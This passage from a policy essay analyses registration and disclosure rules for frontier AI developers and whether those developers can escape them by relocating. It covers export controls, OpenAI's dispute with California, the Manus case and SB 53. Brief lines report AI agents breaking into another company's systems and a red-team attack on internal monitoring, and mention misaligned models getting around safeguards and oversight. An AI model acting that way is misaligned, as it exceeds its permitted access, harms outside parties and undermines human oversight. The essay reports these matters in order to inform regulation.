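# Registration or disclosure for frontier AI developers that can relocate

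## What registration and disclosure each ask of a developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, the developer counts as a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Illinois and the European Union also have laws for such companies.

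In all these places, developers know far more about their models than any official does, especially about unreleased models. They may also be able to move, or to arrange their business so that a lighter rule applies, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. A government can require developers to publish and report certain facts, or go further and require them to register with an authority and accept its oversight. Closer oversight should reveal more, but it also gives developers more reason to leave, and the authority would learn very little about them after they left.

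### The tools, and how they run together

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) separates four tools that American debates about AI often mix up: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It distinguishes disclosure from registration mainly by who receives the information. A company discloses information to the public but registers with the government, usually before it may start the activity, and it must keep its entry up to date or face a sanction. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, for instance, anyone who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and a wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison.

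Sorting duties by who receives the information works less well for the new AI laws. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how California and New York require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and also to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, meaning use of a model inside the company, whether or not it is ever released. By recipient, those summaries would look like registration, yet California keeps no register. Whether a developer must enrol is a clearer test. Registration is a legal duty to be enrolled with an authority, and to keep the entry current, in order to operate lawfully. Disclosure is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority, with no need to enrol first.

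Supervision goes beyond both, because an authority continues to oversee the developer and can demand records, inspect and order changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises American nuclear plants this way, with on-site inspectors who can see monitoring data in real time. A licence is permission that the authority grants only if the applicant meets set standards. A vaccine maker, for example, submits its laboratory and clinical results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits for a decision before it may sell. Guha and colleagues contrast this kind of review with registration, which they liken to a "check-the-box activity". In an independent audit, an outside body other than the regulator checks a developer's practices or models.

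The difference between a register and a licence matters politically. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the US executive order of June 2026 on sharing frontier models with federal evaluators is voluntary, and its text rules out interpreting it as authorising mandatory licensing. Critics of licences worry about competition as well as state power. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of pre-release approval much more easily than startups.

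In practice, though, the categories blur, as Guha and colleagues emphasize. American pesticide "registration" is in effect a licence, because the agency weighs costs and benefits in detail before it approves a product. Makers of medical devices must all register with the FDA and list their products, but registration is the first step towards approval and factory inspection before sale for only the riskier devices. A disclosure duty can also work like a licence, or even a ban, if only a few companies can afford to comply. And if a government must review an audit before a model is released, it has in effect created a licence.

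So a law's name is a poor guide to what it does. More useful questions are how the authority finds the developer, how it checks what the developer reports, what it can do if the developer leaves the jurisdiction or never enters it, and what the penalties are for a breach.

Older registration and disclosure schemes have a discouraging record on checking compliance. Guha and colleagues cite a study of registered clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample broke federal reporting requirements. Officials avoided punitive action, although late reports could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Food labels, a form of disclosure, have a similar weakness. The FDA gave up random sampling, and in 1994 Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. These examples show that enrolling companies, or making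 them publish, achieves little if nobody checks, though neither shows that the tools cannot work.

Registration can add a dependable list of names. Guha and colleagues point out that an agency collecting incident reports has to know which company and system each report concerns, and a register lets it match reports to both. Proposals for a national register rest on the same reasoning. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats such a register as legal infrastructure on which later rules can build.

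The usefulness of disclosure also depends on who can act on the information. According to Guha and colleagues, public disclosure works well in securities markets partly because investors can sell their shares or sue, and because analysts turn dense filings into something ordinary buyers can use. An unreleased AI model has no buyers, so for internal risk, a report to an authority with powers of its own looks more useful than a public notice.

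### Why internal risk is hard to inspect

When a developer sells access to a model, outsiders soon learn a lot about it, because users complain, researchers run tests, and competitors and journalists look for faults. A model that only employees can use gets none of this outside scrutiny, and it may be riskier. Kwon and Casper note that developers internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs.

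Whether a law covers a developer may depend on how much computing power it used and what its model can do, but an authority often cannot demand these facts until it has established that the law applies. Kwon and Casper give the example of a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, officials could request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), but they would still have to know whom to ask. New York's registration requirement solves part of this problem by making large developers identify themselves, but it does not identify the systems they run internally.

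Developers can also reasonably object that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list facts that would help an outsider judge the risk: how much of a company's internal computing goes to such models, how long the models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some of this is commercially sensitive. Rivals could infer from a sudden shift in computing power that a new training run has begun, and speed up their own work in response. Details of safeguards could also help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing short summaries and giving the rest in confidence to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They think this would address most of the objections, but concede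 that a developer may still not want a regulator to see an embarrassing practice.

Confidentiality removes one reason to withhold information, but it doesn't ensure that the information is true. The quarterly reports in California and New York are summaries without the underlying test data, and in January 2026 Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking them independently. The reports can also lag behind changes to a model. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day through February and give it new tools. If the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. Both laws also refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so a developer can leave something out without clearly breaking the rule.

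Direct inspection can find things that a written report would miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is one exercise at one company, but it suggests that even an honest report would have been incomplete, because a developer cannot report weaknesses it has not found. An authority would need skilled staff to do such work itself, and Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

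Some behaviour is hard to foresee even with full access. AEI therefore argues against government approval, because an official certificate of safety gives false assurance if developers cannot predict or eliminate their own models' failures. Guha and colleagues add that further training, better prompts or new software tools can raise a model's capabilities after the initial assessment. This is a strong argument against a licence that declares a model safe, but a much weaker one against registration or inspection, since an authority can ask what a developer tested and found without certifying anything.

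### Five kinds of move

"The company will leave" can mean several things, most of which do not free a developer from most rules. Whether a territory's law applies to a developer depends on its nexus, meaning a link to the territory such as an office, a training run or customers there.

A developer can change its place of incorporation, which is largely paperwork and doesn't require staff to move. Moving its headquarters and staff is harder, because researchers may refuse to go. It can also train its models in data centres elsewhere while its engineers stay where they are and work remotely. Finally, it can stop selling in a territory, or choose not to enter that market in the first place.

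| Move | Link that the move cuts | Links that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporate elsewhere | Legal home | Staff, hardware, customers |
| Move headquarters and staff | Offices and the people in them | Legal home, hardware, customers |
| Move training and computing hardware | Place of training | Legal home, staff, customers |
| Withdraw from the market | Future customers | Legal home, staff, hardware, duties from past sales |
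| Never enter the market | No customer link ever forms | Any staff or hardware already there |

Withdrawing and never entering look alike to customers, but the authority at least knows the name of a company that withdraws. That company has usually left contracts, records and perhaps assets behind, whereas a developer that never entered may have left nothing.

Lawmakers can combine several links. New York's law, as Kwon and Casper quote it, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". That wording would still cover a developer that moved its headquarters elsewhere but kept customers in the state or a team working on the model there. The European Union's rules apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Kwon and Casper think the rules also apply to most models that a company uses internally within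 the EU, though they describe key boundaries as untested.

### When a developer stays, and when it reports truthfully

Two simple conditions show how the choice of tool and the choice of nexus interact. The first concerns staying. Let C be the added cost of the rule compared with the rule elsewhere, M the cost of moving, and L the profit from the market that the developer would lose by leaving. The developer stays if

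C < M + L.

In an invented example with all figures over five years, a disclosure duty costs a developer $100 million. Registration with full supervision costs $500 million, mostly because inspections delay the developer's work. Moving staff and hardware would cost $300 million, and customers in the territory bring in $4 billion of profit.

Suppose first that the rule applies only to developers with staff or hardware in the territory. A developer that moves can keep selling to the same customers from abroad, so L is zero. The developer stays if the rule requires disclosure, because complying costs $100 million and moving costs $300 million. It leaves if the rule requires supervision, because complying would cost $500 million, and the state then gets neither inspections nor reports.

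Now suppose the rule applies to any developer with customers in the territory. Moving its offices would cost the developer $300 million and remove none of its duties. To escape them, it would have to give up the market, and L would be $4 billion even if withdrawing cost nothing (M = 0). Supervision would cost only $500 million, so the developer stays. A small state cannot rely on this rule as a large one can, because its market is worth less. If its customers were worth only $200 million, the developer would accept the disclosure duty but withdraw rather than accept supervision.

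The other condition concerns honesty. Let p be the chance that the authority detects a false or missing report, F the penalty, and G what the developer gains by concealment. The developer reports truthfully if

p × F > G.

Suppose a developer could avoid a delay that would cost it $20 million by hiding a bad test result, and the penalty for hiding it is $50 million. If the authority only reads the reports it receives and catches one false report in ten, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the developer gains by hiding the result. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to one in two, the expected penalty rises to $25 million, which is more than the delay would cost. The state could reach the same expected penalty without inspectors by raising the penalty to $250 million. But if the penalty were $10 million, no amount of inspection would be enough, because even certain detection would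 cost the developer less than the delay. The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to register.

Every supervised company pays for inspection, honest or not, so inspection raises C and gives companies more reason to leave. A higher fine costs an honest developer little, unless it fears being punished by mistake. A state whose rule depends on location may therefore do better with a disclosure duty backed by a large fine, so long as the authority has some real chance of catching a lie and can collect the money. Collection is uncertain once the developer's people and assets are abroad, but a state with a large market can threaten to end market access, the legal ability to sell to customers there. If $4 billion of profit is at stake, avoiding a one-in-ten chance of exclusion is worth $400 million to the developer, provided it believes the state would carry out the threat.

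The actual calculation is more complicated, because developers also care about their reputation and employees may report what inspectors miss. No penalty can make a developer disclose a fact it does not know, such as the result of a test it never ran. In that case, only a duty to test, or an inspector who does the testing, would help.

A rule that depends on customers also has a gap. A developer that trains a model abroad, uses it only inside the company and sells nothing in the territory has no customers there to lose. If the developer sells other models there, the state can make those sales conditional on reports about the internal ones too, but only if it writes that requirement into the rule. Kwon and Casper found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires detailed model reports only when a developer places the model on the market. For models that stay inside the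 company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

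## Whether frontier developers can move

In the example above, moving staff and hardware cost $300 million, low enough that the developer would rather leave than accept supervision. That figure is probably far too low for a large American developer that wants to leave the country, because the federal government could block most of what the company needs at the border. Moving between American states is much easier, and so is keeping a single product out of a foreign market.

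### Leaving the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a frontier AI company from leaving and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape the US government's influence entirely, perhaps because of strict federal regulation or a political dispute. Moving abroad and renting American data centres would not achieve this, since the government could still enforce its rules through the data centres' owners. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including model weights, out of the country.

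Export controls would stop a developer from taking its chips abroad. The chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten by executive order, and taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop the developer from moving its money. Once he has identified an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block any transaction in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company could hardly set up overseas without such transactions, so this power would matter even if the company left all its chips behind. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and anyone who defies the restrictions can go to prison.

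A secret move looks hopeless because a frontier developer would need to move millions of AI chips, whereas smugglers often carry them in batches of a few thousand, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research expects that it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The company would need new chips to replace that capacity, and the US government could press chipmakers to refuse by threatening their access to American equipment and software. The company also could not use any international bank that wants to do business in the United States, so it might struggle even to pay salaries.

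Whether frontier developers can move depends largely on where their computing is. Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of how each developer's computing is spread across countries, although planned data centres seem to fit the pattern.

Some readers of the essay objected that the government has been lenient about chips so far, since the president has gone out of his way to let Nvidia sell them to China and companies are already building data centres in the Middle East. The author took this as weak evidence that the administration would be more permissive than the essay assumes, but thought the cases differ. When Nvidia sells chips abroad, its profits, jobs and tax payments stay in the United States, and foreign buyers come to rely on American technology. The government can also restrict chip sales later, whereas it can hardly force a company to come back. This last point is only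 partly convincing, because chips already abroad are hard to get back too.

Another reader doubted that American export rules currently cover model weights. If they don't, a company could lawfully send its weights, its most valuable asset, abroad until the president issued a new order. The essay's statement that moving the intellectual property would be illegal would then be true only if the president acted first, and copying files takes far less time than shipping hardware.

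A slow departure might also be harder to stop than a sudden one. Over two years or more, where a developer installs its next chips matters more than where its existing ones are. The Biden administration issued a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. Redwood Research still expects a substantial backlash against gradual moves, and thinks a company would find it very hard to disentangle itself from American banks and cloud providers.

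People can leave more easily than companies. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, a French developer, and make up much of its staff. Mistral buys fairly large quantities of American chips, and the US government apparently has not objected. According to the essay, staff can probably go abroad, but not with the intellectual property, money or chips they would need to keep up, and the government would probably react more strongly if many left than if a few did. Strict regulation might therefore encourage some of a developer's researchers to start a new company abroad, even if it could not drive out the developer itself.

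Export controls and emergency powers matter only if the president is willing to use them, and Redwood Research thinks the will exists. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls AI dominance a "national security imperative", and both parties in Congress have supported limits on chip sales abroad. The essay adds that the United States has pressed even close allies, for example by using sanctions to make European companies follow its policy on Iran. A court ruling against President Trump's tariffs raised some doubt about the reach of emergency powers, but Redwood Research considers outright restrictions legally safer than tariffs, which are taxes.

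A president would have most reason to block the departure of a company that was trying to escape supervision he supported. He might be less eager to stop a company that was fleeing a law he had opposed, especially if it was moving to a close ally. The argument is therefore stronger for a federal register that the president supports than for one that Congress imposes on him. If federal restrictions made moving more expensive than supervision, the developer in the earlier example would stay, even under a rule that depended only on location.

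### Moving between American states

A developer that moves from California to Texas doesn't export anything. It can keep the same bank, investors, cloud provider and data centres, so it only has to pay to move people and offices. Companies sometimes accept that expense, as several crypto firms did when they left New York over its rules.

The best-documented threat to leave by a frontier developer is OpenAI's, which arose from a corporate restructuring rather than an AI safety law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm, which in 2025 it wanted to turn into a more conventional company. State officials and advocacy groups resisted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, the company's leaders talked about leaving the state if it put regulatory obstacles in the way, when the dispute threatened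 $19 billion of funding.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be a California company and had "no plans to leave", according to Bisnow's *Report says OpenAI could leave California, but company denies it*. Bisnow, which covers commercial property, also noted that OpenAI had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices and was among the state's fastest-growing office tenants. A company can break or sublet leases, but one still adding space on that scale does not look ready to move.

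*OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, a later Asianet Newsable article that also relays the Wall Street Journal, suggests that the two sides resolved the matter in a telephone call. In its account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that he would neither leave the state nor sue it if Bonta blocked the restructuring. OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as the heart of California's economy, which, according to the article, hinted at what the state could lose. Bonta had been ready to sue but held back after the company agreed to several conditions.

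In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, subject to the boards' legal duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. This is a softer commitment than the one described in MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), which summarised the attorney general's announcement as saying that OpenAI had agreed to remain in California. A board that decided its mission required a move could presumably make one. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice, including all the material facts, before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the notice at OpenAI's expense.

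The memorandum gives California no explicit veto over a move, but it does give the state time to respond before a decision is final. The state would have less time if a company simply announced its departure. OpenAI also cannot end the arrangement without California's written consent.

Leaving California might not have freed OpenAI from the state's attorney general. He supervises charitable assets, and according to the memorandum, his authority extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Incorporating OpenAI's nonprofit in Delaware had not exempted it, and moving its head office to Texas probably would not have either if it kept assets or business in California.

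An ordinary company has no charitable assets, so California would have less leverage over it. The OpenAI case is therefore weak evidence of whether other developers would leave to avoid registration or inspection. It does suggest that a company can use a threat to leave in bargaining even if it has little wish to go, and that a state does not have to give in if it finds another link to the company.

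### Manus and the reach of the country it left

Manus, a start-up that sells an AI agent for tasks such as coding and market research, moved abroad, but it is not a frontier developer. It builds no model of its own and runs its agent on Western companies' models, as Crellin reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). It therefore had no frontier model weights or huge stock of training chips to take abroad.

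Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a lawyer's analysis, traces the history of the company behind the agent Manus. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 reportedly developed the agent's early version. A related company appeared in Singapore around 2023, and in mid-2025, a few months after the agent's release, Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff there. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Crellin writes that the move let Manus get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

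China stepped in only after Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the company, reportedly for $2 billion or more. In January the Commerce Ministry said it would assess the deal under several sets of rules, including those on technology exports and data transfers. Officials called two of the founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters, as cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

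Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The published decision gives no reasons, but Chambers suggests a plausible legal basis. Chinese law covers foreign investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the decision refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than shares in the Singapore company. Officials could therefore treat the research that began in Beijing, the team and the product as a single continuing project, regardless of where the owner was registered. Companies cannot easily avoid this approach through paperwork, but nobody can tell in advance how much connection to China is enough for it to apply. Chinese law also rules out any appeal.

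The order came only after the purchase had closed in December and Meta had integrated the business, as the law firm O'Melveny (2026) noted. Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices and investors had received their money, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*. Meta maintained that the deal complied with the law, but by June it had cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems, as The Business Times reported in *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus announced on 1 September that it was operating independently again, and some users had to back up and restore their data during the separation, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In October its parent company said it had raised more than $500 million from investors including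 Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, as AsiaOne reported in *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

China undid the sale of Manus even though the company had moved its headquarters and most of its staff. The legal theory probably mattered less than the founders being in Beijing and unable to leave. Few democratic governments could stop founders from leaving the country over a commercial deal, so other states should be careful about assuming they could do the same.

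The order also differs from supervision because officials can block a sale once and then check that the buyer has handed the company back. A supervising authority needs records and test results year after year to learn what a developer's unreleased models can do, and it would struggle to get them from a company whose people and computers were all abroad.

### Leaving a market or withholding a product

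A developer can also stay where it is and stop selling in a territory. American export controls do not prevent this. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft, but within days said the company had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up all its European customers.

Holding back one product costs much less, because the company keeps the rest of its business. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how governments and companies behave strategically over AI rules, report that Meta and Apple have kept their newest models out of Europe or released them there late, and that both companies blamed uncertainty about the law. A company that wants lighter rules has an interest in blaming regulation for a delay, but the uncertainty is real. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes how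 the AI Act applies alongside data protection law, product safety rules and liability for harm caused by algorithms, so a company can face several kinds of penalty without knowing how much care would satisfy the authorities.

If companies withhold products because the rules are unclear, a government could get some of them released by clarifying its rules without weakening them. But clearer rules won't help if the reason is that compliance costs too much. Public statements about "legal uncertainty" rarely show outsiders which reason applies, and a regulator that takes them at face value may weaken a rule that companies would have accepted.

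Lancieri and colleagues describe the wider problem as a sequence of decisions. A government adopts a rule, and companies either comply or evade it. The government can then tolerate the evasion or enforce harder, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects its residents. Companies that find enforcement too burdensome can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they would not accept its censorship rules.

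If governments tolerate evasion, companies can play lenient places off against strict ones. If every government insists on its own rules for any company with customers in its territory, companies may have to build separate products or abandon some markets, and they lose the savings from selling one product everywhere. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and regulatory fragmentation. Common rules would reduce both problems, but Lancieri expects them only among groups of countries with similar interests, if at all, because governments treat AI as a matter of international competition.

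The severity of fragmentation depends on what each government requires. A developer could send the same company details and safety documents to five registers with little extra work. Satisfying five supervisors who each ordered different changes to the same model would be much harder, and a developer might reasonably prefer to leave a small market. Governments that want their rules to cover any developer with local customers therefore have a reason to start with registration and common reporting forms, and to coordinate before they add inspections.

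Developers can also avoid a rule based on customers. Völkerrechtsblog points out that companies can settle in a permissive jurisdiction and reach a stricter one through intermediaries. If a developer sells its model only to a foreign software company, which then builds it into a product for European customers, the developer may argue that it never entered the European market. A law can deal with this by covering indirect sales or by making the intermediary responsible for obtaining the developer's information.

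A European government that adopts strict supervision based on location has more reason to fear departures than the US government does. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which withdrew Biden-era safety measures, as an invitation to companies elsewhere to shift operations to the United States. American export controls would not stop such moves, and other countries may lack the means to prevent them.

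### Which moves are realistic

Leaving the country looks close to impossible for a large American developer as long as the president objects. It can move its headquarters to another state, though doing so is disruptive, and it may be able to train models in another state without relocating staff. A small company that builds on other developers' models can move abroad in a few months, as Manus did, but the country it leaves may still have power over its founders or its future sale.

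| Move | Developers for which it looks feasible | Main obstacle or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporate elsewhere | Most developers within the United States; small companies across borders | Often changes little, since laws can apply through staff, assets or customers |
| Move headquarters and staff | Large developers between states; small companies between countries | Employees may refuse, and the federal government could block a large developer's move abroad |
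| Move training and hardware | Large developers that rent data centres in several states | Export controls on chips, and the shortage of comparable capacity abroad |
| Withdraw from the market | Developers that earn most of their revenue elsewhere | Lost profit, which is greatest in a large market such as the EU |
| Never enter the market | New or foreign developers, and established ones for a single product | Delayed or lost sales |

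State law therefore often most needs to cover the moves that are easiest to make. Suppose a developer with its headquarters in San Francisco trains a model in a Texas data centre and lets only its own employees use it. The developer has not left California in any ordinary sense, and it need not break any federal rule. Training in Texas would let it avoid a California law that applied only to training inside the state, but not one that applied to any frontier developer with staff or customers in California.

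## California: disclosure duties and the lawsuit against OpenAI

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish and report but not to register. It covers a San Francisco developer that trains its models in Texas, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses, not by where it trains. The developer would therefore gain little by moving its hardware to another state, and the duties are light enough that it has little reason to try. But less than a year after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

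### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual third-party audits, and have a "kill switch" for shutting models down. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

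Newsom then asked three experts how the state should govern AI. One was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) urged lawmakers to preserve the vetoed bill's "trust but verify" approach, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) built the experts' recommendations around the same phrase. The report took no position on any bill. It drew partly on the history of industries that knew about dangers before the public did. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies documented climate risks internally. The report concluded from this history that governments should use companies' expertise but also have outsiders check the companies' claims.

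SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires very little outside checking. A California State Assembly analysis describes a July 2025 version that required annual third-party audits from 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. According to another Assembly analysis, lawmakers also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

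### The case for disclosure without supervision

A government that regulates a fast-moving technology early may write useless rules, but if it waits for better evidence, it may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report on AI safety. In 2025 they could cite clear evidence of some harms from AI, such as scams, but the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and loss of control was thin, though growing. Disclosure rules let a government act early because they produce some of the evidence that later rules will need.

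In the months after the SB 1047 veto, developers began to get much of their progress from using more computing power to run models, not only to train them. A detailed safety standard that assumed the older approach would soon have been out of date. A duty for developers to describe their own safety practices adapts more easily, because they have to update the description.

Disclosure also costs developers little. According to the legislature's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them put most of the required model information in the documents they usually release with a new model. For a company that already publishes, C in the staying condition set out earlier (C < M + L) is therefore close to zero. It would save almost nothing by leaving, even if moving were easy and it could keep all its customers. The state saves money too,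 because it doesn't need an agency that can test frontier models. California assigned the receipt of reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, and left penalties to the attorney general.

Public documents also let people outside government do some of the checking. Wiener's office made this point in a California State Senate press release, which contrasts SB 53 with European rules under which companies submit their safety plans privately to an agency. Researchers, journalists and employees can compare a company's published promises with what it later does.

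The case gets stronger as more states adopt similar duties, because a developer then gains less by moving between them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer.

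*Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a first step that will inform later policy, but also calls for a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Several of its writers also worked on the 2025 California report, and one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. These ties give them an interest in the law, so their doubts about it are more telling than their praise.

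The argument's weak point is that disclosure helps future lawmakers only if what developers disclose is reasonably complete and true. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Bommasani and colleagues recommended trust and verification together, so their report supports only part of what California enacted.

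### What SB 53 requires

The main duties differ in who receives the information and in what triggers them.

| Duty | Who must comply | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Public | By the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed |
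| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

The framework must describe how a large developer approaches ten matters, including the capabilities it considers potentially catastrophic, its use of third-party evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The state sets no standard for any of these, but the law requires the developer to comply with the thresholds and safeguards it chooses. A developer that promises less therefore faces less risk of enforcement. As a partial check, a developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification.

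A transparency report covers basic facts about a model, such as its release date, its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a developer never has to publish a report on a model that only its employees use.

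The confidential summaries are supposed to fill that gap. They are due quarterly, unless the developer tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing that it will follow another "reasonable" schedule. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither it nor New York's law mandates particular tests, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

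Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. The law does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the originals or inspect anything else. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

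If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours, not 15 days, to tell an appropriate authority such as the police. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an aggregated, anonymized summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. It may be useful evidence for legislators, but outsiders won't be able to use it to check a particular company.

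With no inspectors, enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting problems. SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* points out that this excludes thousands of lower-level staff, as well as freelancers and temporary workers. An engineer who happens to see a false risk summary might not qualify. The criticism goes a little too far,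 though, because SB 53 expressly preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations.

California has no list of the developers it regulates. This matters little while only a few well-known companies train models on this scale, but if a less visible developer didn't come forward, the state would have to find it some other way. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. Each year the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered.

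### How much a $1 million penalty matters

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers, depending on the violation's severity. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

A large frontier developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even for a company right at that threshold, the maximum penalty is small:

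$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue.

That is about 17.5 hours of revenue. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the share falls to 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

However, the developer's gain from breaking the law matters more than its revenue. The developer in the earlier example gains $20 million by hiding a bad test result, so neither a single $1 million penalty nor one at the earlier draft's $10 million cap could deter it, even if the state were certain to find out.

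The attorney general might be able to claim several violations for one act of concealment. If the developer left the result out of a required summary, made a false public statement about it and broke its own framework, he could argue for three violations and up to $3 million in penalties. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost much more. But for the expected penalty to exceed a $20 million gain, the state would need more than 20 violations at the maximum penalty, or more than 40 if the developer had an even chance of escaping detection.

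SB 53 also gives California no way to suspend a developer's sales in the state. If a developer left, the attorney general could still sue it for penalties over past violations, but he could not use this law to threaten its access to Californian customers. The law expressly leaves other existing legal remedies intact, and the state relied on them after the Hugging Face breach.

### The Hugging Face breach

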